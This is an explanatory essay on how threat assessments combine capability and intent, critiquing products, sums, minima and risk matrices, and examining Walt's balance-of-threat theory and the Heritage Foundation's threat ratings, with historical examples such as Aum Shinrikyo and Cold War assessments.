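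Luce and Narens also point out that a product can become a sum, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(capability × intent) = log(capability) + log(intent)

For physical quantities such as momentum, which is mass times velocity, they call the logarithmic version equally satisfactory, just less conventional. Adding the logarithms of capability and intent therefore ranks actors in the same order as multiplying the original numbers, provided that no factor is zero. Whether capability and intent "really" add or multiply depends on which numbers are being combined.

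*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) combines an attacker's motivation with exposure, traceability and how up to date the systems are. Its formula adds the weighted logarithms of these scores and converts the total into a likelihood between 0 and 1, so the odds of an incident are a weighted product. Because zero has no logarithm, the formula first adds a small constant to each score. The size of that constant strongly affects the estimated odds for an unmotivated attacker. If motivation has a weight of 1 and all else is equal, an attacker with no motivation has about a hundredth of the odds of one with maximum motivation when the constant is 0.01, and about a thousandth when it is 0.001.

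### Cox on risk matrices

Instead of multiplying, many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that gives a priority level for each combination of two ratings, usually frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables, which people use to assess risks in areas such as counterterrorism and road building.

Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but each small spill counts as negligible,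 so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, a matrix might divide probability and severity, both on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. If every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75, a hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 rates medium, with an expected loss of 0.065. One with 0.40 and 0.35 rates low, with an expected loss of 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the matrix always ranks such a pair wrongly, while random choice would rank it correctly about half the time.

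Eight to Late (2009), a management blog that explains Cox's paper, says that this pattern is quite common. Lists of threats may well show it too, since many of the best-armed states are friendly and many hostile groups are weak. Whether a single adversary's intent depends on its capability is a separate question, which Cox took up in another 2008 paper, on terrorism.

Cox also objected that ratings are partly subjective, so two users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Priority levels are a poor basis for dividing a budget, Cox argued, because a matrix doesn't show how much risk each dollar would remove.

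Multiplying real quantities is still valid. In the fuel example, multiplying how often the fuel leaks by how much escapes each time gives the correct answer. The mistake was to replace those quantities with broad ratings.

Cox recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Krisper would avoid them altogether. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes them as useful for explaining risks to non-specialists and comparing issues within one system, but warns against using them to assess absolute risk. Yet in the fuel example, the matrix failed to compare two leaks in one system correctly. Careless design adds further errors. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*, most of the papers reviewed had coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

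### The minimum and the weighted geometric mean

An analyst with only ordinal ratings could use the lower of the two as the threat score. A then scores 2 and B scores 3, and B stays ahead under every numbering in the table, because relabelling both scales in the same way cannot change which rating is lower. This method assumes that the levels match across the scales, so that medium capability is comparable to medium intent. Analysts may find that hard to judge, but it is a weaker assumption than multiplication requires.

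Because the minimum ignores the higher rating, it produces many ties. On a five-by-five grid, nine of the 25 cells have a minimum of 1, so a case rated lowest on both scales ties with one that combines the highest capability with the lowest intent. The minimum is therefore better for a first sorting of cases than for a final ranking.

The weighted geometric mean is closer to the product. It raises each factor to a power before multiplying, with the powers adding up to 1:

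score = capability^w × intent^(1 − w)

When w is one half, the mean gives the same ranking as the product. Other weights let an agency treat one factor as more important. In the earlier example, A scored 0.9 on capability and 0.1 on intent, B scored 0.3 on both, and their products tied at 0.09. If intent has a weight of two thirds, A's mean is 0.21 and B's is 0.30. If capability has that weight, A's mean is 0.43 and B's is still 0.30. Like the product, the mean is zero when either factor is zero, and its rankings don't change with the units, but relabelling ordinal ratings can still reverse them.

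The weights also need a justification. The probability equation leaves no choice of weights, because raising P(attempt) to a different power from P(success given attempt) gives a number that is no longer the probability of a successful attack. An agency that gives intent more weight is building an index of concern, and should be able to explain what the index is for. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) similarly treats the rule for combining likelihood and severity as a choice, describing several options, each with its own assumptions and effect on which risks come first.

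### A reminder to ask two questions

Defenders of threat = capability × intent can defend it as a checklist of two questions, with no arithmetic. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance*, for US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, is similarly flexible about method. It accepts any method that a laboratory can record, as long as the method considers threat, likelihood and consequence together.

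Asking the two questions separately is useful because the answers can be wrong for different reasons. In the 1930s the British feared that Germany would wipe out London from the air at the start of a war. As Jervis explains in *Deterrence and Perception*, they were wrong about both intent and capability. The German air force existed mainly to support ground troops, and had neither plans nor aircraft for strategic bombing. The British also overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, because they extrapolated from a few First World War raids. They needed evidence about German plans to correct the first mistake and better research on bombs to correct the second.

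The example also shows that a reminder can do little alone, since British officials already had beliefs about both questions. They needed to test those beliefs, but according to Jervis they put surprisingly little effort into estimating the damage, and both appeasers and their opponents had reasons to accept a frightening estimate.

The checklist defence doesn't help an assessor who multiplies three ratings and compares the result with a department's risk tolerance. An analyst who uses the multiplication sign only to mean "and" also can't argue from the formula that halving an adversary's intent halves the threat.

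## What happens when one term is near zero

Betts's statement that the threat is zero if either factor is zero applies both to an actor that could do great harm but has no wish to and to one that badly wants to but can't. Analysts rarely know that either factor is exactly zero, so they also need to know how the product behaves when one factor is close to zero.

### Strong but friendly

International relations scholar Alexander Wendt gave an example of the first kind in *Constructing International Politics* (1995). He argued that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are its friends and the North Koreans are not. The numbers were illustrative, as North Korea did not test a nuclear device until 2006.

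If capability is proportional to the number of weapons, the product matches Wendt's judgment only when North Korea's intent is more than 100 times Britain's. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) estimates that Britain had 225 warheads in January 2026 and North Korea about 60, so four times the intent would now be enough. If an official puts British intent at exactly zero, any North Korean intent at all makes North Korea the greater threat, however many warheads Britain has.

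Wendt's own claim goes further than the formula. Neorealists explain world politics by the distribution of material power, and Wendt replied that weapons by themselves explain nothing, because their effect depends on what states believe about each other. His example supports the idea that threat is near zero when either capability or intent is near zero, but this would also hold if threat were the minimum of the two instead of their product.

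The end of the Cold War is the usual historical example. In November 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, NATO adopted a new strategy. The alliance judged that the threat of a full-scale attack on all its European fronts had "effectively been removed", although the Soviet Union still had much larger conventional forces than any other European state and a nuclear arsenal that only the United States could match.

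This was not purely a fall in intent, as Greenhough's account suggests. Soviet troops had already left Hungary and Czechoslovakia and were due to leave Poland and Germany by 1994, which made a surprise attack harder whatever Moscow intended. The nuclear arsenal is a clearer example, because it stayed large while relations improved. NATO did not treat the remaining danger as zero, and still considered Soviet military power the most significant factor in the European balance, "even in a non-adversarial and cooperative relationship".

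### Hostile but weak

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is a well-documented example of the second kind. Shoko Asahara started it as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. After a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse themselves.

Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Yet the programme failed completely, as Bleek explains in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. In 1990 members drove trucks around the Japanese parliament, Narita airport and two US naval bases, spraying a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even a member who had slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1993 they sprayed a strain of anthrax bacteria used in vaccines, and again there were no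 known human casualties.

Aum's biological programme fits Betts's rule. Intent was about as high as it could be, but capability was close to zero, and so was the harm. Asahara came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like Aum into a dead end. But the cult was also working on chemical weapons, and it released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to CNAS (2011), an American research organisation, the two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

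A near-zero score for one weapon is therefore weak evidence about the next, and perhaps even about the same weapon if the group keeps trying. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 40 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts, and a group that learns from its mistakes has a better chance. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the conclusions of Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members of the cult and thought that failures like Aum's may be "less a source of comfort than a warning".

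Aum was a very odd group, and Bleek warns against generalising from it. He also thinks its failures suggest that biological attacks are harder than people often claim, so a low capability score for the biological programme would have been accurate.

### How much a small error matters

An extra 0.1 of intent added 0.09 to actor A's score, because A's capability was 0.9. A 0.1 error in estimating A's intent would change the score by the same amount, but if A's capability were 0.1, that error would change it by only 0.01. Likewise, an error in capability matters most when intent is high. An agency with one spare analyst should therefore have that person study intent if the actor is a strong, friendly state, and capability if it is a weak, hostile group.

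When intent is near zero, a small error in it can change the threat by a large factor. Suppose an analyst puts a friendly state's intent at 0.001 when the true figure is 0.01. The estimate is off by only 0.009, but it makes the threat look a tenth of its real size. If capability is scored from 0 to 1, the threat score is wrong by at most 0.009. But if capability means the amount of damage, as it did for Singer, the error in the threat has no such limit. For an arsenal that could kill ten million people, the same mistake about intent leaves out 90,000 expected deaths.

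### Zero today, but not for long

A state with a capability of 0.9 and no hostile intent scores zero, and so does a state with an intent of 0.9 and no weapons. A coup in the first could raise its intent to 0.9 and its score to 0.81 within days, whereas the second would first have to build an arsenal. The product ranks them equally because it has no term for how quickly either factor can change.

In 1971, Australian planners thought a serious Indonesian attack very unlikely. Vandepeer records that they also expected several years' warning of any change in Indonesia's intention or capability. This was reasonable for capability, since ships, aircraft and trained crews take years to assemble and are hard to hide, but optimistic for intention, which can change faster. According to NATO's 1991 strategy, the transformation of Central and Eastern Europe began in 1989, only two years earlier, and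 relations can worsen as fast as they improve.

Relations worsened with Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal. The NATO Defense College contrasts the alliance's 2010 strategy, which rated the threat of a conventional attack on its territory as low, with its 2022 strategy, which called Russia the "most significant and direct threat" and did not rule out an attack. Someone who put Russian intent near zero in 2010 could have been right at the time and still have given poor advice to a government ordering equipment for 2022.

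Such a government needs an estimate of intent over the whole period. If a friendly, well-armed neighbour has a 2 per cent chance each year of falling under a hostile regime, the chance that this happens within ten years is about 18 per cent. Some planners avoid making this estimate by assuming maximum intent, which has its own drawbacks.

### No attempts on record

Analysts may also put intent near zero because an actor has never been known to attack. The longer the record, the stronger this evidence is. If the probability of an attempt is p each year, and the years are independent, the probability of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p to find the highest value reasonably compatible with an empty record. The answer is about 3/n, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. They call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as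 data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) assessed the chances of nuclear war over the previous 66 years, during which none occurred. Under the rule of three, that record is compatible with any annual probability up to 3/66, or about 4.5 per cent. At 4.5 per cent a year, the world would have had a one in twenty chance of getting through all 66 years without nuclear war. The true probability may be far lower, but that cannot be established from the peaceful record alone. Lowering the upper limit to one in a thousand a year would take 3,000 peaceful years.

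Americans are surely right to think that the chance of a deliberate British nuclear attack is much smaller than one in a thousand. Their confidence comes from what they know about Britain, since it has had nuclear weapons for far less than the 3,000 years needed to justify that confidence from its record alone. They know much less about a secretive new group, so a record of no attacks is weaker evidence in that case. Even a tiny probability per trial can add up over very many trials, as with AI systems that people run millions of times.

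The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an attempt. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial reports a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. In Aum's case, the authorities did not notice the spraying in 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Before that attack, an analyst counting known biological attacks by Aum would have counted none.

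Entering a literal zero also prevents new evidence from changing the estimate. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence, so odds of zero stay at zero. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times as likely if a state is planning an attack as if it is not. That warning should raise an analyst's probability of an attack from 0.001 to about 0.5, but no number of warnings would raise it from zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a probability of zero to anything that is not logically impossible.

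### Harm without intent

The problems so far arise when a term is treated as zero but is actually small, or when it is zero only for a time. But accidents can still happen even if intent is zero and stays zero.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee completed *The Likelihood of War with the Soviet Union up to 1966* in 1962, eight months before the Cuban missile crisis. The committee thought Soviet leaders unlikely to start a nuclear war on purpose and was most concerned about one starting through miscalculation. In passages that Vandepeer reproduces, it described three ways this could happen. One side might misjudge what the other would tolerate, wrongly believe that the other had lost the resolve to use nuclear weapons, or fail to see where an ally's policies were leading. The committee also saw a risk, "however remote", that a mechanical or electrical fault would launch a missile, or that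 someone would launch one against their government's wishes because of a misunderstanding.

Other agencies had similar fears. The University of Toronto has collected Canadian, British, American, Australian and New Zealand assessments from the 1950s and early 1960s. It reports that all five countries' intelligence communities thought general war was most likely to start through miscalculation and wrongful escalation.

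Miscalculation does not quite refute Betts. A government that fires because it believes it is cornered does intend to fire, even if it had no such intention a week earlier. If intent means the probability of an attempt during the year, an analyst can include the chance of such a crisis in it. But a missile launched by an electrical fault can destroy a city even though intent is zero, because nobody attempted anything.

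An analyst can repair the calculation by adding a term. If capability is the damage that a launch would do, then for rare events

expected damage ≈ capability × (probability of deliberate launch + probability of accidental launch)

Reconciliation between two states can bring the probability of a deliberate attack to zero, but only disarmament eliminates the chance of an accident. Even Singer's plan to hand the weapons to the United Nations would have left some chance of one, though probably a smaller one if nobody kept the weapons ready to fire.

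The extra term also changes Wendt's comparison. If every weapon has the same small chance of going off by accident, 500 British weapons are 100 times as likely to cause an accident as five North Korean ones. Friendship doesn't reduce that risk, although better safety equipment might.

Accidents are not counterexamples to Betts's claim if a threat requires intent by definition. But under that definition, a threat score of zero does not mean that people are safe, and a government that allocated its budget according to threat scores would spend nothing on preventing accidents.

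### Capability from somewhere else

A zero for capability can mislead if the analyst has counted only what the actor already owns. The September 2001 attackers hijacked the planes they used. Aum bought assault rifles and a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. According to Bleek, the group also seems to have tried to steal anthrax bacteria from a laboratory, and when that failed, a sympathiser gave it access to the vaccine strain.

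Multiplying the two terms is sound here, but the estimate of capability is wrong. An actor's capability includes what it could buy, borrow or steal, which is much harder to assess than a stockpile because it depends on other people's security, prices and loyalties. It can also change overnight. A defence ministry expects years of warning before a neighbour builds a navy, but it can't expect the same warning about a group that needs only one stolen vial.

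### When a zero is safe to use

Multiplying capability by intent gives a threat score of zero when either is zero. This is a merit when the harm requires both factors and the analyst has positive evidence that one will be missing for the whole period being assessed. A group that wants to fire a nuclear missile next month, but has no missile and no possible supplier, should not rank high on a list of next month's missile threats, however strong its intent.

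Multiplying by zero hides danger when the analyst wrote zero because nobody had seen an attempt, because relations are good this year, or because the actor's stores are empty. An analyst can check by replacing the zero with a small, plausible number and seeing whether the decision changes. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the friendly locksmith steals $20,000 from a neighbour, the expected loss is 20 cents a year, which the neighbour can still treat as zero. For the arsenal that could kill ten million people, the same probability means 100 expected deaths a year, which is enough to justify a hotline between the two capitals and a few people to watch for changes in intent.

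## Walt's four sources of threat and the missing rule for combining them

Stephen Walt, an American scholar of international relations, proposed balance-of-threat theory in a 1985 article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, and developed it in a 1987 book, *The Origins of Alliances*. According to the theory, states usually ally against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the most powerful one.

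Walt amended balance-of-power theory, which Kenneth Waltz had restated in 1979. Waltz argued that states with a free choice join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. The two world wars fit this argument badly. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States joined it, the advantage grew to more than two to one. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together spent about 4.5 times as much on defence as Germany did. If power alone decided alliances, some of these countries should have joined Germany. Walt argues that they opposed Germany because it was more threatening to them than the coalition was, even though it was weaker.

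### The four factors

Walt traces threat to aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions.

Aggregate power is a state's total resources, including its population, industry, armed forces and technology. Proximity matters because a state can attack its neighbours more easily than it can attack distant countries. The *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, treated a king's neighbours as enemies and the neighbours' neighbours as friends. Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty with acceptable losses. A rich country that spends its defence budget on border forts has a lot of aggregate power but little offensive capability.

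Aggressive intentions are what other governments believe a state wants to do. Walt's example was Libya under Muammar Qaddafi, which had modest forces but seemed so aggressive that several stronger states worked together against it. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before the First World War, similarly wrote that Britain had no objection in theory to one group of states dominating Europe if this made for peace, and opposed such a group only when it became aggressive.

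Three of Walt's four sources of threat (power, proximity and offensive capability) belong to capability in the formula threat = capability × intent. Only the fourth, aggressive intentions, belongs to intent.

Even offensive capability has no agreed measure. In 1999 the political scientist Robert Powell argued with Walt about a closely related idea, the offence-defence balance. Suppose that winning a war is worth 1, losing it is worth 0, and fighting costs c either way. If a state wins with probability p when it attacks and with probability q when its enemy attacks first, its expected payoffs are p − c and q − c. Powell points out in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies* that one natural measure of the advantage of attacking is the difference between these payoffs, p − q, which does not depend on c. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the advantage is 0.2 whatever the cost of fighting. Walt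 had called that cost essentially identical to the offence-defence balance. An analyst who follows Walt could therefore score a state as less offensive because the cost of fighting has risen, while one who uses Powell's formula would leave the score unchanged.

### Alliances in the Middle East

A threatened state can balance (ally with others against the source of the threat) or bandwagon (ally with the source). Walt expected most states to balance, because a state that joins the dominant power has to trust it to stay benevolent and will have less influence than it would on the weaker side, which needs its help more.

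To test this, *The Origins of Alliances* examines the diplomatic history of the Middle East from 1955 to 1979. Walt identified 36 alliances, involving 86 decisions by individual governments, and used the historical record to judge why each government had joined. The alliances included formal treaties and informal commitments.

Balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, which occurred mostly among weak and isolated states. Governments in the region cared little about the global balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. They usually sought allies against one another, so a hostile neighbour mattered more than a distant superpower. The superpowers chose their regional allies mainly to compete with each other.

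Walt also examined rival explanations for alliances. He found that shared ideology was a weaker cause than external threat, and that movements demanding a single central authority tended to divide their members. Egypt and Syria, for instance, merged in 1958 in the name of Arab unity and separated three years later. Foreign aid and political penetration (covert or indirect influence on another country's politics) made existing alliances more effective but rarely created them.

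This is good evidence that power alone is a poor guide to alliances, but weaker evidence about what threat consists of. Walt judged each government's perception of threat from a record that already included the alliance, and a historian who knows that two states allied against a third can easily see the third as threatening. The study also did not score the four factors numerically, so readers cannot calculate the importance of each one from its results.

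Some of the decisions had little to do with a change in threat. Egypt faced much the same threat as before when its president, Anwar Sadat, abandoned the Soviet alliance in the mid-1970s. According to Walt's *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (1997), Sadat did so because he believed the Soviet Union could not provide the support Egypt needed to regain the Sinai peninsula from Israel.

### No rule for combining the factors

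Walt held that all the sources of threat are likely to play a part in a particular case, but that nobody can say in advance which will matter most. *Walt* (2008), a blogger's reading notes on the 1985 article, quotes its summary as calling threats "the product of several different sources". "Product" here evidently means "result", though readers who know Singer's equation might take it to mean multiplication.

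In the 1997 article, Walt calls the level of threat a function of the four factors and says that an increase in any of them raises the threat if the others stay the same. This condition rules out using the lowest score as the level of threat, because the lowest score doesn't change when a higher one goes up. Sums and products of positive scores both meet the condition, but they can rank threats differently.

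Suppose a government scores two other states from 1 to 5 on power, proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions. State X, a distant and friendly great power with a large navy and air force, gets 5, 1, 5, 1. State Y, a moderately powerful and slightly hostile country not far away, gets 3, 3, 3, 2.

| Rule | State X | State Y | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | X |
| Sum, with intentions counted twice | 13 | 13 | Equal |
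| Sum, with proximity counted twice | 13 | 14 | Y |
| Product | 25 | 54 | Y |
| Product, with power and offensive capability squared | 625 | 486 | X |

The theory predicts that the government will ally with Y against X if it adds the scores, and with X against Y if it multiplies them. Walt's condition gives no reason to prefer either rule, or any of the weights in the table.

The condition settles some comparisons, since a state that scores higher on one factor and no lower on the others is the greater threat under any permitted rule. But the more factors there are, the less often this happens. Two five-point scales give a clear order for two thirds of pairs. Four such scales allow 625 combinations of scores and 195,000 pairs. Only 50,000 of those pairs, about 26 per cent, have a clear order, and the order of the rest depends on the weights.

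Real states are not spread evenly over the possible scores, so the theory may give a clear answer more often than this in practice. In the Cold War, for example, most of Western Europe allied with the United States, the stronger superpower, against the Soviet Union. From Bonn's position, one might score the United States 5, 1, 4, 1 and the Soviet Union 4, 5, 5, 4. The sums are 11 and 18, and the products are 20 and 400. The Soviet Union scores higher either way, and still would unless power had an enormous weight. Because the result depends so little on the rule, the case supports balance of threat over balance of power but can't show how the factors combine.

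In other cases the factors changed together, so a historian could give either one most of the credit. For example, France, Russia and Britain drew together against Germany between 1902 and 1907. Walt attributes this partly to Germany's growing power and partly to a growing conviction that its aims were unusually aggressive. He also remarks that states often become more ambitious as they become stronger.

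There is some reason to multiply power by proximity. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whom Walt cites, argued in 1962 that a state's strength declines with distance from home. If an army loses half its strength by the time it reaches a distant border, then doubling the army adds half as much strength there as it would close to home. If power and proximity were added instead, doubling the army would increase the threat by the same amount at any distance. But Boulding's argument doesn't automatically extend to intentions, and long-range missiles have weakened it even for power.

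### Fitting the theory to any alliance

If analysts choose the weights after an alliance has formed, they can explain almost any choice between X and Y. They can attribute an alliance against X to concern about its power, or an alliance against Y to concern about its proximity. They can also explain a decision to side with the threatening state as bandwagoning. Romania reluctantly aligned with Nazi Germany in 1940 and later switched to the Soviet Union, and Walt can explain both moves by Romania's weakness.

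Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, made a similar complaint about realism as a whole, the school of thought that explains world politics mainly by states' pursuit of power and security. Vasquez used the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's test for judging theories that researchers amend in response to awkward evidence. An amendment counts as progress if it leads to new predictions and some of them turn out to be right. If the amendments only absorb evidence that the old theory got wrong, the research programme is degenerating. Vasquez concluded that realists' repeated amendments to Waltz's claim about balancing showed a degenerating tendency.

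Balance of threat was one of these amendments. Waltz's theory predicts alliances against the strongest state, but states often ally against a weaker one, and Walt's version counts those alliances as evidence for realism. *現實主義典範的進步或退化*, a Taiwanese article on the debate, summarises the charge that realism contains so many conflicting hypotheses that at least one always passes.

Waltz and several other realists replied to Vasquez. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, argued that most historians and philosophers of science had given up Lakatos's model, so failing its test proved little. Walt also accused Vasquez of mistaking disagreements among realists for signs of decay and of overlooking much of the work in which realism had made progress.

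Walt is right that a school of thought can contain rival theories without being empty, just as two physicists can disagree about dark matter without discrediting physics. But this defence covers disagreements between theories that could each turn out to be wrong. It doesn't help a single theory whose prediction depends on weights that nobody has fixed. This problem doesn't depend on Lakatos either. Powell asks whether experts given the same theoretical argument could reproduce its steps and conclusions. Ten experts who accepted all of Walt's claims and the scores for X and Y could still disagree about which state their government should fear.

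Powell also objected more directly that formal models suggest the claim that states generally balance, whether against power or threat, is "at best very fragile and often fails to hold". Walt's general view of such models was that logical consistency is not enough and a theory must also explain real events. Powell agreed, but the two differed over how much mathematics helps.

The theory could be made testable without much mathematics. An analyst would have to score the states on each source of threat before looking at their alliances, then use the same weights for every case. Even two cases might then be enough to rule out some choices of weights.

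Suppose one government allies against Y instead of X, and another allies against a state that scores 4, 2, 4, 2 instead of one that scores 3, 3, 3, 3. Let p, g, o and i be the weights on power, geography, offensive capability and intentions. For a weighted sum to explain the alliance against Y, 2g + i must be greater than 2p + 2o. To explain the other alliance, p + o must be greater than g + i. Doubling the second inequality and combining it with the first gives

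2g + i > 2p + 2o > 2g + 2i

which is possible only if i is negative, so that hostile intentions make a state less threatening. This contradicts Walt's condition, so no weighted sum can explain both alliances. A weighted product can. If power and offensive capability are each raised to the power 1.5 before multiplying, Y beats X by 162 to 125, and the other alliance fits as well, by 256 to 243.

Analysts have to fix the scales as well as the weights in advance, because a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms would also explain both alliances.

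Comparing a state with itself over time avoids the need to weight the four factors. If a friendly government falls to a hostile one while the country's army and borders stay as they were, Walt's condition alone implies that its neighbours should feel more threatened. If they then loosen their ties with each other, either the theory has a flaw or something else has changed. Walt wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (January 2026) that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats. Such reactions test the fourth factor better than most older cases do, because the United States' perceived intentions had changed while its size and location hardly had.

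Even then, a researcher has to rule out other explanations. Walt's 1997 article lists several reasons why an alliance may weaken while the threat stays about the same. Charles de Gaulle strengthened his position at home by taking France out of NATO's integrated military command. New Zealand's politicians damaged the country's alliance with the United States in the mid-1980s by barring warships without certification that they carried no nuclear weapons. Walt thinks neither country lost much security, because the United States continued to protect both in practice. These explanations are sensible, but a researcher who uses them to explain away every failed prediction will never find that threat doesn't matter.

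### Estimating the weights from data

Statisticians usually work out unknown weights from many cases. With data on hundreds of pairs of states, they could use logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each factor changes the odds that one state joins an alliance against the other.

The method has its own combining rule. It adds the weighted scores to get the logarithm of the odds that a state provokes an alliance, so each extra point on a factor multiplies those odds by a fixed amount. If a point of power multiplies them by 1.5 and a point of hostility by 2, a state that gains one of each has three times the odds it had before. To test whether hostility makes power matter more than this, a researcher has to add a term that multiplies the two scores and estimate its weight too.

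Measuring intentions is a bigger obstacle. Researchers can measure national capabilities with a standard index of population, industry, energy use and armed forces, and they can easily look up the distance between two capitals. For intentions, they have to rely on substitutes, such as whether a state is a democracy or how often it votes with another at the United Nations. Some scholars infer how well two states' interests match from their existing alliances. This measure can be useful for predicting wars, but using it to predict alliances is close to circular.

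### Experiments on power and perceived intent

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by inventing a country, changing one detail at a time and asking people how threatening the country seems. This tests how individuals form perceptions of threat, which is what Singer's equation describes. It can't show how governments act on those perceptions.

The simplest suitable experiment has four versions. The country is weak or strong, and friendly or hostile, and each participant reads one description. If we score a weak or friendly country 1 and a strong or hostile one 3, adding and multiplying predict these average ratings:

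| | Weak, friendly | Strong, friendly | Weak, hostile | Strong, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Product | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Under addition, strength raises the rating by 2 whether the country is friendly or hostile. Under multiplication, it raises the rating by 2 for a friendly country and by 6 for a hostile one. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

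An interaction of this kind would favour the product only if the steps on the rating scale are equal. The pattern changes if participants use the top of the scale sparingly, so that 9 means much more than three times 3, or if they compress it. For example, replacing the products 1, 3, 3 and 9 with their logarithms to base 3 gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, which removes the interaction. A reversal, such as a bigger navy making enemies more frightening and allies less so, would still count against both rules. Asking participants for the probability of an attack would also help.

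*Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) used experiments to test two explanations of why one group fears another. Realists, and social psychologists who trace conflict to competition between groups, attribute the fear to an imbalance of power. Constructivists such as Wendt, and psychologists who study social identity, argue that a shared sense of identity can reduce the fear. *The impact of value similarity and power on the perception of threat* (García-Retamero, Müller and Rousseau, 2012) later studied power together with similar values instead of shared identity.

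Both pairings are close to capability and intent, and they bear directly on Wendt's argument that Americans fear British warheads less than North Korean ones. But neither identity nor shared values is the same as intent. North and South Koreans share a language and most of their history, yet many South Koreans regard the North as a threat. Someone who learns that a country has similar values may infer that it is peaceful, or may just feel more comfortable with it. If power matters less to people who share an identity with the other country, that is a reason to suspect that intent and capability interact too, but the experiment has not varied intent itself.

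Power is hard to vary on its own for a similar reason. A participant who reads that a neighbour has doubled its army may conclude that it is planning something, much as other Europeans did about Germany before 1914. The higher threat rating then reflects a change in both factors, though the experimenter changed only one. To separate them, the experimenter could state the neighbour's aims in the description and ask participants what they think those aims are before asking how threatened they feel.

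## Threat indices and national terrorism threat levels

Walt could leave open how the sources of threat combine, but the research institutes, security analysts and governments that regularly publish threat ratings have to arrive at a result. Most of the best-known raters name capability and intent, or something close to them, and then decide the rating by judgement instead of multiplying.

### The Heritage Foundation's index

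The Index of U.S. Military Strength assesses American forces and the countries they might have to fight. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing U.S. Vital National Security Interests* (2026), which introduces the latest edition's ratings of adversaries, describes two five-step scales, one for an adversary's behaviour (benign, assertive, testing, aggressive or hostile) and one for its military capability (marginal, aspirational, capable, gathering or formidable).

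Heritage uses behaviour as a stand-in for intent. *Assessing Threats to U.S. Vital Interests* (2024), the corresponding chapter from two years earlier, explains that intent is hard to assess and calls observed behaviour a "useful surrogate" for it. But behaviour also depends on what other countries do. Heritage raised Iran's rating from aggressive to hostile between the two editions, citing Iran's military campaigns with Israel. A country at war behaves with more hostility whether or not it wanted the war, so Iran's leaders may want the same things they wanted in 2024.

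The Heritage Foundation's *Executive Summary of the 2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) rates four countries. The numbers in the table, which are not Heritage's, label the rating steps from 1 to 5 to show how three simple rules would rank the same countries.

| | Behaviour | Capability | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Aggressive (4) | Formidable (5) | 9 | 20 | 4 |
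| Russia | Aggressive (4) | Gathering (4) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Iran | Hostile (5) | Aspirational (2) | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| North Korea | Testing (3) | Capable (3) | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Iran ranks above North Korea if one adds or multiplies each country's ratings, and below it if one takes the minimum. Heritage's analysts call North Korea the greater threat because its nuclear and missile forces are maturing, so they evidently did not just add or multiply the ratings. They used judgement to give nuclear weapons more weight than a five-step scale allows, but a reader who saw only the ratings would not know which country worried them more.

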